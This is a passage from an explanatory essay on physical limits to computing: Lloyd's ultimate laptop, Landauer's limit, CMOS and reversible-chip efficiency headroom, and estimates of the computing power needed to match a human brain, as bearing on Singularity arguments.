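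A more serious doubt is whether every step of a computation needs a fully distinct state. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) designed a quantum computer whose steps do not. Its state is a broad wave spread over many steps of the calculation, so it can work through any number of logic gates while passing through only about three fully distinct states. The longer the calculation, the more gates it completes per second for each joule, without limit. But the machine needs an extra "clock" that grows with the number of gates. Jordan concluded that energy alone does not limit computing speed, and that to derive a limit one must also assume limits on how densely matter can store information and how fast signals travel. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) repeats his point.

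Reilly and Lloyd still use the theorem as a limit on operations. A kilogram of matter in a fixed volume probably does have such a limit, because its storage density and signal speed are finite. But the limit's value is less certain than the precise published figures suggest.

### Bits in a kilogram

A memory can hold only as many bits as it has distinguishable states to represent them: n bits need 2ⁿ states. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a very general limit on this number. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

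2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light. A litre-sized sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, and if it contains a kilogram of matter, the Bekenstein bound is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

Only black holes reach the Bekenstein bound, and a black hole the size of a one-litre sphere, with a radius of 6.2 centimetres, would have about seven times the mass of the Earth. For a kilogram in a litre, thermodynamics sets a much tighter limit. The more disordered a system can be, the more states it has, so Lloyd considered the most disordered form the kilogram's energy could take, which is, to a good approximation, radiation filling the whole litre. With 9 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy, this radiation would have a temperature of 5.87 × 10⁸ kelvins and an entropy corresponding to 2.13 × 10³¹ bits.

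The thermodynamic bound is about 75 billion times lower than the Bekenstein bound, so quoting the Bekenstein bound for an object of this size overstates its possible memory by that factor. Lloyd's figure leaves out some types of particle, but this makes little difference, because even ten thousand times as many types would raise it only tenfold.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

In a 2000 paper, Lloyd combined these limits in an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre computer he called the "ultimate laptop". Its energy is mc², so the Margolus-Levitin theorem allows 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits. An operation here is something as simple as flipping a single bit. Multiplying two decimal numbers takes thousands of such steps, so the figure in FLOP/s would be thousands of times lower.

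To reach this speed, the laptop has to use its entire mass as energy for computing, which is as much energy as 21 megatons of TNT would release. In every reaction that physicists have observed, ordinary matter keeps the same total number of protons and neutrons, so it cannot turn entirely into radiation. Lloyd set this rule aside because a black hole could form and evaporate without obeying it. He compared the laptop's memory to a thermonuclear explosion or "a little piece of the Big Bang". The radiation's pressure on its container would be about a thousand times the gas pressure at the centre of the Sun.

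The laptop also needs complete control over this plasma and almost perfect isolation from everything else. It can remove errors only by radiating them through its surface, so it can tolerate fewer than about one error per ten billion operations. Lloyd calculated that even then, energy would have to flow through the machine at 4.04 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output. He concluded that the heat from error correction "clearly suggests the necessity of operating at a slower speed".

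For these reasons, the ultimate laptop is an upper bound, not a design. A design would have to explain how to write a program into a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, keep it running and read the answer. Lloyd wrote that there was no guarantee anyone would ever reach the limits. *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* likewise describes the laptop as a hypothetical limiting scenario. Lloyd's calculation shows that the best-known physical limits on speed and memory leave enormous room for improvement, but it cannot show that any machine could use that room.

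Lloyd made a more useful estimate for matter that stays as atoms. A kilogram contains roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and in principle each could store one bit. If each bit flips 10¹⁵ times a second, the total is 10⁴⁰ operations per second. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg 2018) also gives 10¹⁵ changes per second as the maximum for molecules, because faster changes involve enough energy to break chemical bonds. The Margolus-Levitin theorem leads to a similar answer, since flipping a bit in 10⁻¹⁵ seconds takes at least 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about the energy Reilly and Lloyd give for a covalent bond.

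Even 10⁴⁰ operations per second is an extremely generous limit. If every operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts, well over a hundred times the power of the sunlight reaching Earth. If it erased only its errors, at one per ten billion operations, it would still give off about 100 gigawatts.

### Signals and heat in larger machines

Light, the fastest possible signal, travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and 300 nanometres in a femtosecond. Sandberg concludes that very fast computers must also be very small, since parts too far apart cannot affect each other within one step. At one bit per atom, a sphere 300 nanometres in radius holds about ten billion bits, so a one-femtosecond step can use no more than that. If the step is ten times shorter, the limit falls by a factor of a thousand.

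This problem is extreme in the ultimate laptop, where each bit can flip about ten billion times before a signal crosses the machine. The laptop could do a vast number of separate calculations in parallel, but not one long calculation in which each step needs results from the far side. Lloyd noted that compressing the machine shortens the delay. If it were compressed into a one-kilogram black hole, the delay would be about as long as a single flip, but the memory would fall to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits and the black hole would evaporate after about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

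Signal delay is the most relevant limit for arguments about minds that think ever faster. The fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres per second, three million times slower than light. A brain-sized machine could therefore run about three million times as fast as a brain before delays hampered it more than they hamper a brain. That is 21 doublings, one more than the speed-doubling example needs. After that, the machine has to shrink or do more of its work in separate parts.

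Anything that depends on the outside world falls behind much sooner. Sandberg points out that communication already runs at close to the speed of light, so it can't get much faster. A signal to the other side of the Earth and back takes at least 0.13 seconds, which would feel like a day and a half to a mind running a million times faster than a human one.

Larger machines are harder to cool because the volume that produces heat grows faster than the surface that gets rid of it. Building on work by Michael Frank, Earley calculated that if a machine erases bits as it computes, its maximum speed grows only in proportion to its surface area. Beyond a certain size, the extra material inside can store data but cannot do much computing. A reversible machine's maximum speed grows faster, in proportion to the square root of the product of its surface area and volume. The second part of *Engines of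 Parsimony* (2020) adds that reversible machines have this advantage only above a threshold size.

Suppose an engineer makes a spherical computer ten times as wide, so that its mass increases a thousandfold. Above the threshold, the maximum speed rises 100-fold if it erases bits and about 316-fold if it is reversible. The maximum per kilogram therefore falls in both cases, and nobody can find the limit for a planet-sized computer by multiplying the limit for one kilogram by the mass of the planet. (At astronomical sizes, gravity lowers the maximum further.)

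The surface limit can be severe even for a small machine. A cube ten centimetres wide, floating in empty space at room temperature, radiates about 28 watts, enough to erase 10²² bits a second. A hotter cube could erase bits faster, because radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, while the energy needed to erase a bit increases only in proportion to temperature. At 1,000 kelvins the cube could erase 37 times as many bits a second. Pumping a coolant through the cube would also remove heat faster, but the coolant channels would take up space that could have held processors.

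### Matching the limit to the claim

The right limit depends on what somebody says will grow and what sort of machine is supposed to do it.

| What the claim is about | Limit to use | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of machines that erase bits | Landauer's limit | 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per second per watt at 300 kelvins |
| Speed of machines made of atoms and molecules | Strength of chemical bonds | About 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram |
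| Speed of any kilogram of matter | Margolus–Levitin theorem, with all mass as energy | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second |
| Memory in ordinary matter | One bit per atom | About 10²⁵ bits per kilogram |
| Memory in a kilogram and a litre of any kind | Thermodynamic bound | About 2 × 10³¹ bits |
| Speed of one closely connected process | Speed of light | 30 centimetres per nanosecond |
| Growth of a machine in size | Heat removal | Speed rises with area if the machine erases bits |

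People often greatly overstate the headroom (the factor by which computing can still grow) by treating 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ as a figure engineers could reach. That figure is almost 36 doublings above 10⁴⁰, or about 71 years of growth at one doubling every two years, and all of that growth would require computing with matter hotter than the core of a star.

The choice of limit also explains why published estimates of when Moore's Law would reach the physical limit differ. Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009) quotes Levitin's estimate that Moore's Law would reach it in 75 to 80 years. The article gives the gap per unit of energy as ten quadrillion. If this means a factor of 10¹⁶, closing the gap takes 53 doublings, or 80 years at 18 months each. Lloyd compared his ultimate laptop with the computers of his own day and found a gap of a factor of 10⁴⁰, which he estimated would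 take 250 years to close. He thought it highly unlikely that Moore's Law would last that long. According to Physics Today, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found even Levitin's estimate extremely optimistic and said that Moore's Law probably had no more than 20 years left.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, so a machine that erases fewer bits per operation can do more operations with the same energy. Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat the limit as the end of all progress in computing.

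Suppose somebody predicts a one-kilogram computer that performs 10³⁰ logical operations per second. The Margolus-Levitin theorem allows a rate about 10²⁰ times higher, and the limit for ordinary atoms allows one about ten billion times higher. But if each operation erases one bit at room temperature, the computer gives off 2.9 gigawatts of heat, about as much power as three large nuclear reactors supply. To run on one kilowatt, it can erase at most one bit per three million operations or so, and its errors alone would use up that allowance unless fewer than about one in 80 million operations went wrong. The prediction is consistent with the laws of physics, but it requires a reversible computer.

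## Measuring how far today's chips are from the limits

Comparing today's best chip with a physical limit requires a common unit. FLOP per joule (FLOP/J) is useful because Landauer's limit is about energy, and electricity and heat already restrict how much computing a data centre can do. The calculation has five steps.

1. Choose the quantity to compare, in this case FLOP/J.
2. Fix the number format. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes more circuitry, and so more energy, than multiplying two 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.
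3. Find the most efficient current chip and divide its operations per second by its power in watts.
4. Calculate the limit by dividing the number of bits a joule can erase by the number of bits each operation erases.
5. Divide the limit by the chip's figure to get the headroom.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (March 2025), a self-described "rough research note", uses much the same method. At room temperature, Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. Forethought assumed 8-bit numbers. Multiplying two of them produces one, which erases eight bits, and Forethought raised this to ten to allow for intermediate results. That gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. Forethought estimated that today's chips achieve about 10¹³ FLOP/J, which is below the limit by a factor of three million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

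### Checking the format and the erasures

Forethought's limit is for 8-bit numbers, but it doesn't specify a chip, number format or source for its figure for today's chips. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) names Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for AI work. The H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts. That is 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule (FLOP/J), one-seventh of Forethought's figure.

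Ho and colleagues assume that the energy for an operation rises with the square of the number of bits, because simple multiplication combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other. On that assumption, the H100's figure is equivalent to 5.7 × 10¹² FLOP/J at 8 bits and 2.3 × 10¹³ at 4 bits. Forethought's 10¹³ is therefore reasonable for a good chip at 8 bits, but much too high at 16 bits. The table keeps Forethought's ratio of ten erasures for every eight bits.

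| Comparison | H100 or equivalent, FLOP/J | Limit, FLOP/J | Headroom in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 7.0 |
| Both 8-bit | 5.7 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.7 |
| Both 4-bit | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 6.4 |
| 16-bit chip, 8-bit limit (a mistake) | 1.4 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 7.3 |

The number of erasures matters more than the format. A circuit with only ten erasures per operation would lose almost nothing except the information missing from the answer, and ordinary circuits lose far more. The 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues use as their model has 16 AND gates with one output each and 12 adders with two outputs each, for a total of 40 bits, and a conventional chip overwrites all of them for the next multiplication. The count grows with the square of the bit width, so an 8-bit multiplier erases about 160. The limit then drops to 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J,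 and Forethought's headroom shrinks from 6.5 orders of magnitude to 5.3. Ho and colleagues also estimate that a real GPU uses roughly ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier. If those transistors erase bits at the same rate, the headroom is 4.3 orders of magnitude.

So 6.5 orders of magnitude is close to the best case for a machine that erases information. A critic could defend a figure of 4.5 orders, a hundred times lower, without disputing any physics.

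The H100 was state of the art in 2023, and better chips have followed. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of GPUs. At that pace, the best chips of late 2026 would reach about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/J at 16 bits, twice the H100's figure. The specifications of a current chip would be more reliable than this projection, but the correction is small on this scale because a factor of two is only 0.3 orders of magnitude.

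### The limit for present transistors

Ho and colleagues also estimated a much closer limit, for the transistor technology in almost all of today's chips, called CMOS. They counted two main costs, switching the transistors and charging the wires that connect them. If an operation switches n transistors and each switch also charges one wire, the energy per operation is

E = n(Q + cℓV²),

where Q is the energy to switch a transistor, c is the wire's capacitance per metre (the charge it stores for each volt), ℓ is its length and V is the supply voltage. They gave each quantity a wide range.

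| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit, for reliability |
| n, at 4 bits | 30 to 3,000 | From a 300-transistor multiplier that is one-tenth active to a fully active circuit ten times as large |
| c | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre | From a tenfold improvement to today's value |
| ℓ | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the expected spacing of transistors |
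| V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 volts today |

If every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, switching uses 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which together allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. Ho and colleagues instead drew thousands of random combinations of values and got an average of 4.7 × 10¹⁵, about half as much, because in many combinations one of the two energies is far above its middle value.

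That figure is for 4-bit numbers. Under the square rule, dividing it by 16 gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J at 16 bits, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so the true headroom could easily be 40 times or 1,000 times. The conversion adds more uncertainty, because the headroom would be about 800 times if energy rose only in proportion to the number of bits.

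Forethought adopted the figure of roughly 200 for the current paradigm, but that doesn't match its own starting point of 10¹³ FLOP/J. At 8 bits, the limit from Ho and colleagues is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, only about 120 times that starting point.

The estimate has not yet been tested rigorously, because chips are still about a factor of 100 below it. It could be too high or too low. It counts only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and omits the much longer ones to memory, which makes it generous. But it also excludes optical connections, carbon nanotubes, processing inside memory and reversible computing, any of which could take chips past it.

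### Epoch's ceiling from transistor size

*Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, derived a ceiling on speed instead. In its data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all of the progress.

The model projects both trends forward until each reaches a limit. In most of the simulations, transistors stop shrinking between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, with the lower figure roughly the size of a silicon atom. Designers can then still divide the same number of transistors among more cores, until the cores become too small to work well. The median dates for the two limits are 2030 and 2033. By then a GPU reaches between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the model includes no further source of improvement.

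The H100's 10¹⁵ operations per second appear to reach Epoch AI's ceiling, because the two figures count different operations. The H100 figure is for 16-bit operations on tensor cores, which are special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, while the ceiling is for 32-bit operations without tensor cores. Since AI relies on tensor cores, the ceiling is little guide to AI performance.

The assumption about size has held up less well. Epoch AI used the name of the manufacturing process as a proxy for transistor size because the two had moved together in the past. In today's "3-nanometre" process, however, the gates of neighbouring transistors are about 48 nanometres apart. In June 2026 IBM announced a process below one nanometre, which by name is almost at Epoch AI's floor. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that it fits nearly 100 billion transistors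 on a chip the size of a fingernail. If that is one square centimetre, each transistor has a patch about 32 nanometres wide. IBM also stacks the transistors vertically, and Epoch AI's model does not account for three-dimensional designs.

So IBM's announcement neither confirms nor refutes the forecast of a plateau between 2027 and 2035, but it does suggest that the 0.7-nanometre floor is a poor guide to when density will stop rising.

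Epoch AI also converts its ceiling into 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar over three years. A GPU at the ceiling would perform roughly that many FLOP in total over three years, so the conversion is right only if the GPU costs one dollar, and the figure isn't reliable enough to reuse.

### What keeps chips above Landauer's limit

In 2014 the computer scientist Igor Markov, in *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, sorted the known limits into five levels: fundamental physics, materials, devices, circuits and whole systems. He asked whether each limit was tight enough to obstruct progress, and found some "hopelessly loose". Landauer's limit is loose in this sense. Switching one gate in a modern chip takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, according to Ho and colleagues, which is 34,000 to 34 million times Landauer's limit. The obstacles that matter today are at the levels above fundamental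 physics.

Reliability accounts for a factor of 10 to 100. An energy barrier between 0 and 1 keeps a bit from flipping, but random heat motion can push it over a barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). If the barrier is only kT ln 2, that probability is one half. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, limiting errors to one every couple of years requires an error probability of about 10⁻²⁷ per switch. The barrier then has to be about 62 kT, or 90 times Landauer's limit.

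The remaining gap comes mostly from the amount of charge each switch moves. At 0.7 volts, a switching energy of 10⁻¹⁶ joules corresponds to about 1,800 electrons, though one would be enough in principle. Switching energy falls with the square of the voltage, but Markov put the practical minimum for a transistor at about 0.2 volts. Going from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would cut the energy by a factor of 12. Low-voltage circuits are also slow and leak more current relative to the useful work they do.

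Wires are harder to improve than transistors. Their capacitance per metre barely changed between 2007 and 2022, so shrinking transistors helps only to the extent that it shortens the wires. Markov reported that wires, together with the repeaters that boost signals along them, used 30% to 60% of a conventional chip's energy. In fast chips, 50% to 80% of gates were repeaters.

Memory is further away and takes more energy to reach. Ho and colleagues give rough figures of 150 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) for a 16-bit operation, 600 for sending one bit across a chip and 5,000 for reading one bit from main memory. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 530 operations, so a chip is efficient only if it uses each number many times before fetching another. Even at its peak rate, the H100 uses about 700 femtojoules per operation, so arithmetic accounts for about a fifth of its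 energy.

Distance also limits speed, and Markov considered this one of the few tight limits. A calculation that takes 10¹² steps on one processor needs on the order of 10,000 steps on a flat array, however many processors it has, because signals have to cross the array. A three-dimensional array reduces that to about 1,000. Stacking chips helps, but the speedup is much smaller than the increase in the number of processors.

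Cooling limits how much of a chip can run at once. Until about 2004, each generation of transistors used less power in proportion to its smaller area, so a chip of a given size gave off no more heat than before. This ended when voltages stopped falling. Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have been too hard to cool, and designers have since had to leave part of each chip, called "dark silicon", idle.

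Running the chip at a very low temperature takes extra energy for cooling. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, describes a superconducting memory bit that switches at −269°C using an estimated five times the physical minimum energy. Even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from that temperature to a warm room, and real ones need more. Amir notes that refrigeration considerably shrinks the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. A single memory bit also has no long wires to charge, and charging them causes much of a processor's inefficiency.

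Most of these obstacles are engineering limits, and engineers have overcome such limits before. Markov gives the example of the lasers used to print circuits. Their light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which should have kept them from making features smaller than about 70 nanometres, but chipmakers were using them for 14-nanometre processes by distorting the mask to compensate for the blur. This is a good reason not to treat the 200-fold estimate as final, but it isn't evidence that engineers can reach Landauer's limit, which would require solving all of these problems together.

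### How reversible computing works

Reversible computing would remove Landauer's limit on computation and, more usefully, some of the energy that chips waste far above that limit. ACM Ubiquity's *Is Computing in Reverse the Next Big Thing?* explains that a reversible circuit needs as many outputs as inputs, matched one to one. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, a, b and c. It returns a and b unchanged, and flips c only if a and b are both 1. If c starts at 0, it ends up as "a AND b", and running the gate again restores the original bits.

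A long calculation with such gates piles up leftover bits. Landauer thought these would fill the memory, and gave up on the idea. In 1973 his IBM colleague Charles Bennett proposed uncomputation, which runs the calculation forward, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backward, returning the leftover bits to their starting values without erasing them. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), this takes twice as long as an ordinary calculation. In 1989 Bennett showed that a little more memory could greatly reduce the extra time.

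Reversible logic alone saves almost nothing on an ordinary chip, because the way the chip charges its wires and transistors wastes much more energy than the erasures do. A conventional gate connects a wire directly to the full supply voltage V. If the wire's capacitance is C, this loses ½CV² as heat, however good the transistor, and the gate later dumps the stored charge to ground. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually and then draws the charge back into the power supply. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the loss for a slow ramp as

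E = (RC/T)CV²,

where R is the resistance of the path and T is how long the ramp lasts. If T is ten times RC, the loss is a fifth of the conventional one. If T is a hundred times RC, it is a fiftieth. In practice, some loss remains at any speed, and leakage grows the longer the ramp lasts, so beyond some point going slower wastes energy.

Thornton explains that adiabatic circuits need reversible logic because the charge can return to the supply only along a path that undoes the computation. If a gate erases its inputs, there is no such path, and the circuit loses energy on the scale of CV² instead of kT ln 2. Reversible logic could therefore start to save energy at the switching energy of a modern chip, which is about a million times Landauer's limit. This answers the common objection that avoiding erasures seems pointless so far above the limit.

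Markov had a different objection, that conventional chips lose too much energy in their wires for reversible logic to help. This is true of chips that keep their ordinary power supply. But a supply that ramps its voltage gradually can recover charge from a wire as well as from a transistor.

Adiabatic circuits are slower and need more hardware. Halving the energy per operation roughly halves the speed. Most adiabatic designs carry every signal on two complementary lines, which roughly doubles the number of devices, and they need a power supply that produces several precisely timed voltage ramps. Thornton thinks the circuits are unlikely to be used in general-purpose processors and expects them to suit highly repetitive calculations. AI work is a candidate because it divides easily among many chips, so more chips can make up for slower ones.

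That trade loses money at recent prices. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. Suppose a reversible chip had the same price, speed and energy use, and its owner could halve its energy per operation by running it at half speed. To do the same work in the same time, the owner would have to buy a second chip for $30,000, and would save $1,500 of electricity over five years. Slow reversible chips make sense only if chips become much cheaper relative to power, or if a data centre cannot get more power at any price.

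### What the test chips have shown

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built prototype reversible chips in the 1990s. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic test chips. Many worked as expected, but none of the programmes reached the scale a commercial product needs. DeBenedictis compares the repeated funding of similar projects to an "infinite loop".

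DeBenedictis blames the inductor, the coil in the power supply that holds the recovered energy between cycles. It has to handle about as much power as the original chip used, and if it loses much of that, the logic's savings disappear. He proposes making the inductor from superconducting material. By his calculation, one layer is enough for a small controller chip in a quantum computer, but a high-end AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds. The figure for AI chips is more believable because it counts against his own proposal.

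The best-known recent test chip is Ice River, from the London company Vaire Computing, whose co-founder Hannah Earley wrote the analysis of reversible machines in *Engines of Parsimony*. Before the chip arrived, Clarke reported in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that the promised 50% saving came from computer simulations. Kahn (2025) reported in May that Vaire's initial tests also suggested the chip would halve electricity use, though nobody had independently verified this. In a test that August, the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

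Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a secondhand account, gives "energy-recovery factors" of 1.77 for a simple bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. If the factor is the conventional circuit's energy divided by Ice River's, the capacitors saved 44%, while the adder, which did some computing, saved only 29%, in line with the Science News figure.

Ice River is a real advance because it combines reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the same chip. DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. But ordinary GPU progress delivers the same factor of 1.4 in about 16 months, and Ice River contains little more than shift registers and adders, made in a 22-nanometre process that was already in use in 2014. Vaire is aiming for an AI processor approaching 4,000 times the efficiency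 of existing ones, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*. FirstPrinciples reports that the company plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) called Vaire's component promising but said that further demonstrators were still needed. No test chip so far justifies adding reversible computing's theoretical gains to a forecast.

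### Turning headroom into years

If efficiency doubles at a steady pace, the time until it reaches a limit is

years = doubling time × log₂(headroom).

The 2.7-year doubling time that Ho and colleagues cite equals growth of 29% a year. The table also includes an optimistic assumption of 40% a year to show how much the rate matters.

| Limit | Headroom | Doublings | Years at 29% a year | Years at 40% a year |
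|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS, low estimate | 40 | 5.3 | 14 | 11 |
| CMOS, central estimate | 200 | 7.6 | 21 | 16 |
| CMOS, high estimate | 1,000 | 10 | 27 | 21 |
| Landauer, 1,600 erasures per operation | 10^4.3 | 14.3 | 39 | 29 |
| Landauer, 160 erasures per operation | 10^5.3 | 17.6 | 48 | 36 |
| Landauer, 10 erasures per operation | 10^6.5 | 21.6 | 58 | 44 |

The CMOS estimates start from the H100 in 2023, so with growth of 29% a year, the headroom in the central estimate runs out in about 2044. Errors in the headroom have a fairly small effect on that date, because a limit twice as high adds only one doubling, or 2.7 years. An error in the growth rate has more effect because it changes how long every doubling takes.

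The years in the table also depend on progress continuing at full speed until chips reach the limit. If progress instead followed a logistic curve with the same initial pace, chips would reach only half the limit by the listed date.

Which of the two limits applies matters a great deal to the Singularity argument. In the speed-doubling example, a ceiling of three doublings made the explosion trivial, while a ceiling of twenty left it almost intact. Energy efficiency is not the same as speed, but the 200-fold limit for present transistors allows 7.6 doublings, which is closer to three than to twenty, and Forethought's Landauer estimate allows slightly more than twenty. A defender who relies on better chips for twenty doublings therefore needs a successor to CMOS that nearly reaches Landauer's limit or passes it.

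## Converting computing power into intelligence

The room that physical limits leave for a Singularity depends on how much computing power intelligence needs. If a few hundred watts of present chips can do the work of a human mind, even the 200-fold limit for present transistors is well above the level that Good and Chalmers need. If a human mind takes a billion times as much computing power, a 200-fold gain would hardly help. The usual yardstick is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

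### Estimates of the brain's computing power

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do every cognitive task a brain can. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough, though a cleverer design might need far fewer.

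Carlsmith gives most weight to an estimate based on counting the brain's signals. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron affects another. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals reach synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Modelling whether each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which is also 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He thinks learning probably fits within this range too, and that the brain's other chemical signals add little because most are slower, rarer or less precise.

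Another method starts from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec put the retina at 10⁹ calculations a second, assuming that it only detects edges and motion. Neural networks that predict the retina's real output use about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The whole brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times bigger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy. Scaling up Moravec's figure therefore gives at most 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the brain, while scaling up the networks' figure gives as much as 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith also scaled up from image-recognition software and got 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, using inputs he calls "very made-up".

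Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, can be used to check estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain. On the brain's 20 watts, an ideal machine that erases information could perform about 10²¹ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, or 10¹⁹ with multipliers like today's. Carlsmith doubts that matching the brain takes more than this, but the limit alone doesn't rule it out because the brain may not do anything resembling a FLOP.

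A fourth method compares communication instead of arithmetic. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* counts each signal at a synapse as one step through a network and puts the brain at 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ steps per second. The best supercomputer by this measure at the time reached 2.3 × 10¹³. Supercomputers tend to perform 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second, which would put the brain at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, though Carlsmith had not vetted this estimate.

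Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. In the full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he warns that the experts he happened to interview may lean towards low figures. He also assumes that the computer has all the memory it needs. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did not have enough memory to store the synapses in his brain simulation, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so he had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

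Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that even 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a generous upper bound. He takes the lower firing rate and allows one FLOP per signal. He also thinks that a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could run it directly, which would take much less computation than simulating neurons. He compares this to imitating the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A perfect imitation needed a 3-gigahertz PC, but slightly flawed ones ran the same games on 25-megahertz machines.

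Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run an AI as good at science as John von Neumann, at human speed, after researchers had refined the algorithm for a few years. His largest doubt is that researchers might miss a principle that lets the brain work with little computation, and use brute force instead. He later raised his upper estimate of the brain's storage from 10 to 100 gigabytes, more than the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed for the PC, but he kept his conclusion.

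### Twenty watts of chips

Multiplying chips' efficiency in FLOP/J by 20 watts, the power a brain uses, gives the FLOP/s they can perform on that power. Dividing the result by the brain's FLOP/s gives their computing power relative to a brain's. For example, chips at 10¹³ FLOP/J perform 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 20 watts, which is a fifth of a brain's computing power if a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| Chips | FLOP/J | Brains, at 10¹³ FLOP/s each | Brains, at 10¹⁵ | Brains, at 10¹⁷ |
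|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10¹³ | 20 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 200 times better | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 4,000 | 40 | 0.4 |
| At Forethought's limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 60 million | 600,000 | 6,000 |

Estimates for the brain span a factor of 10,000, far more than the 200-fold headroom of present transistors. The limits are uncertain too. If each operation erases 1,600 bits instead of ten, the figure of 600,000 brains falls to about 4,000. But a better estimate of the brain would be more useful than a better estimate of the limit for judging whether chips at the CMOS limit would be more energy-efficient than the brain.

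A "brain" in the table is only a unit of computing speed. Forty brains could run forty minds at human speed, or one mind forty times faster if its work divides well among processors. Either would require the right software, and the extra computing speed would not make any of these minds more intelligent than a person.

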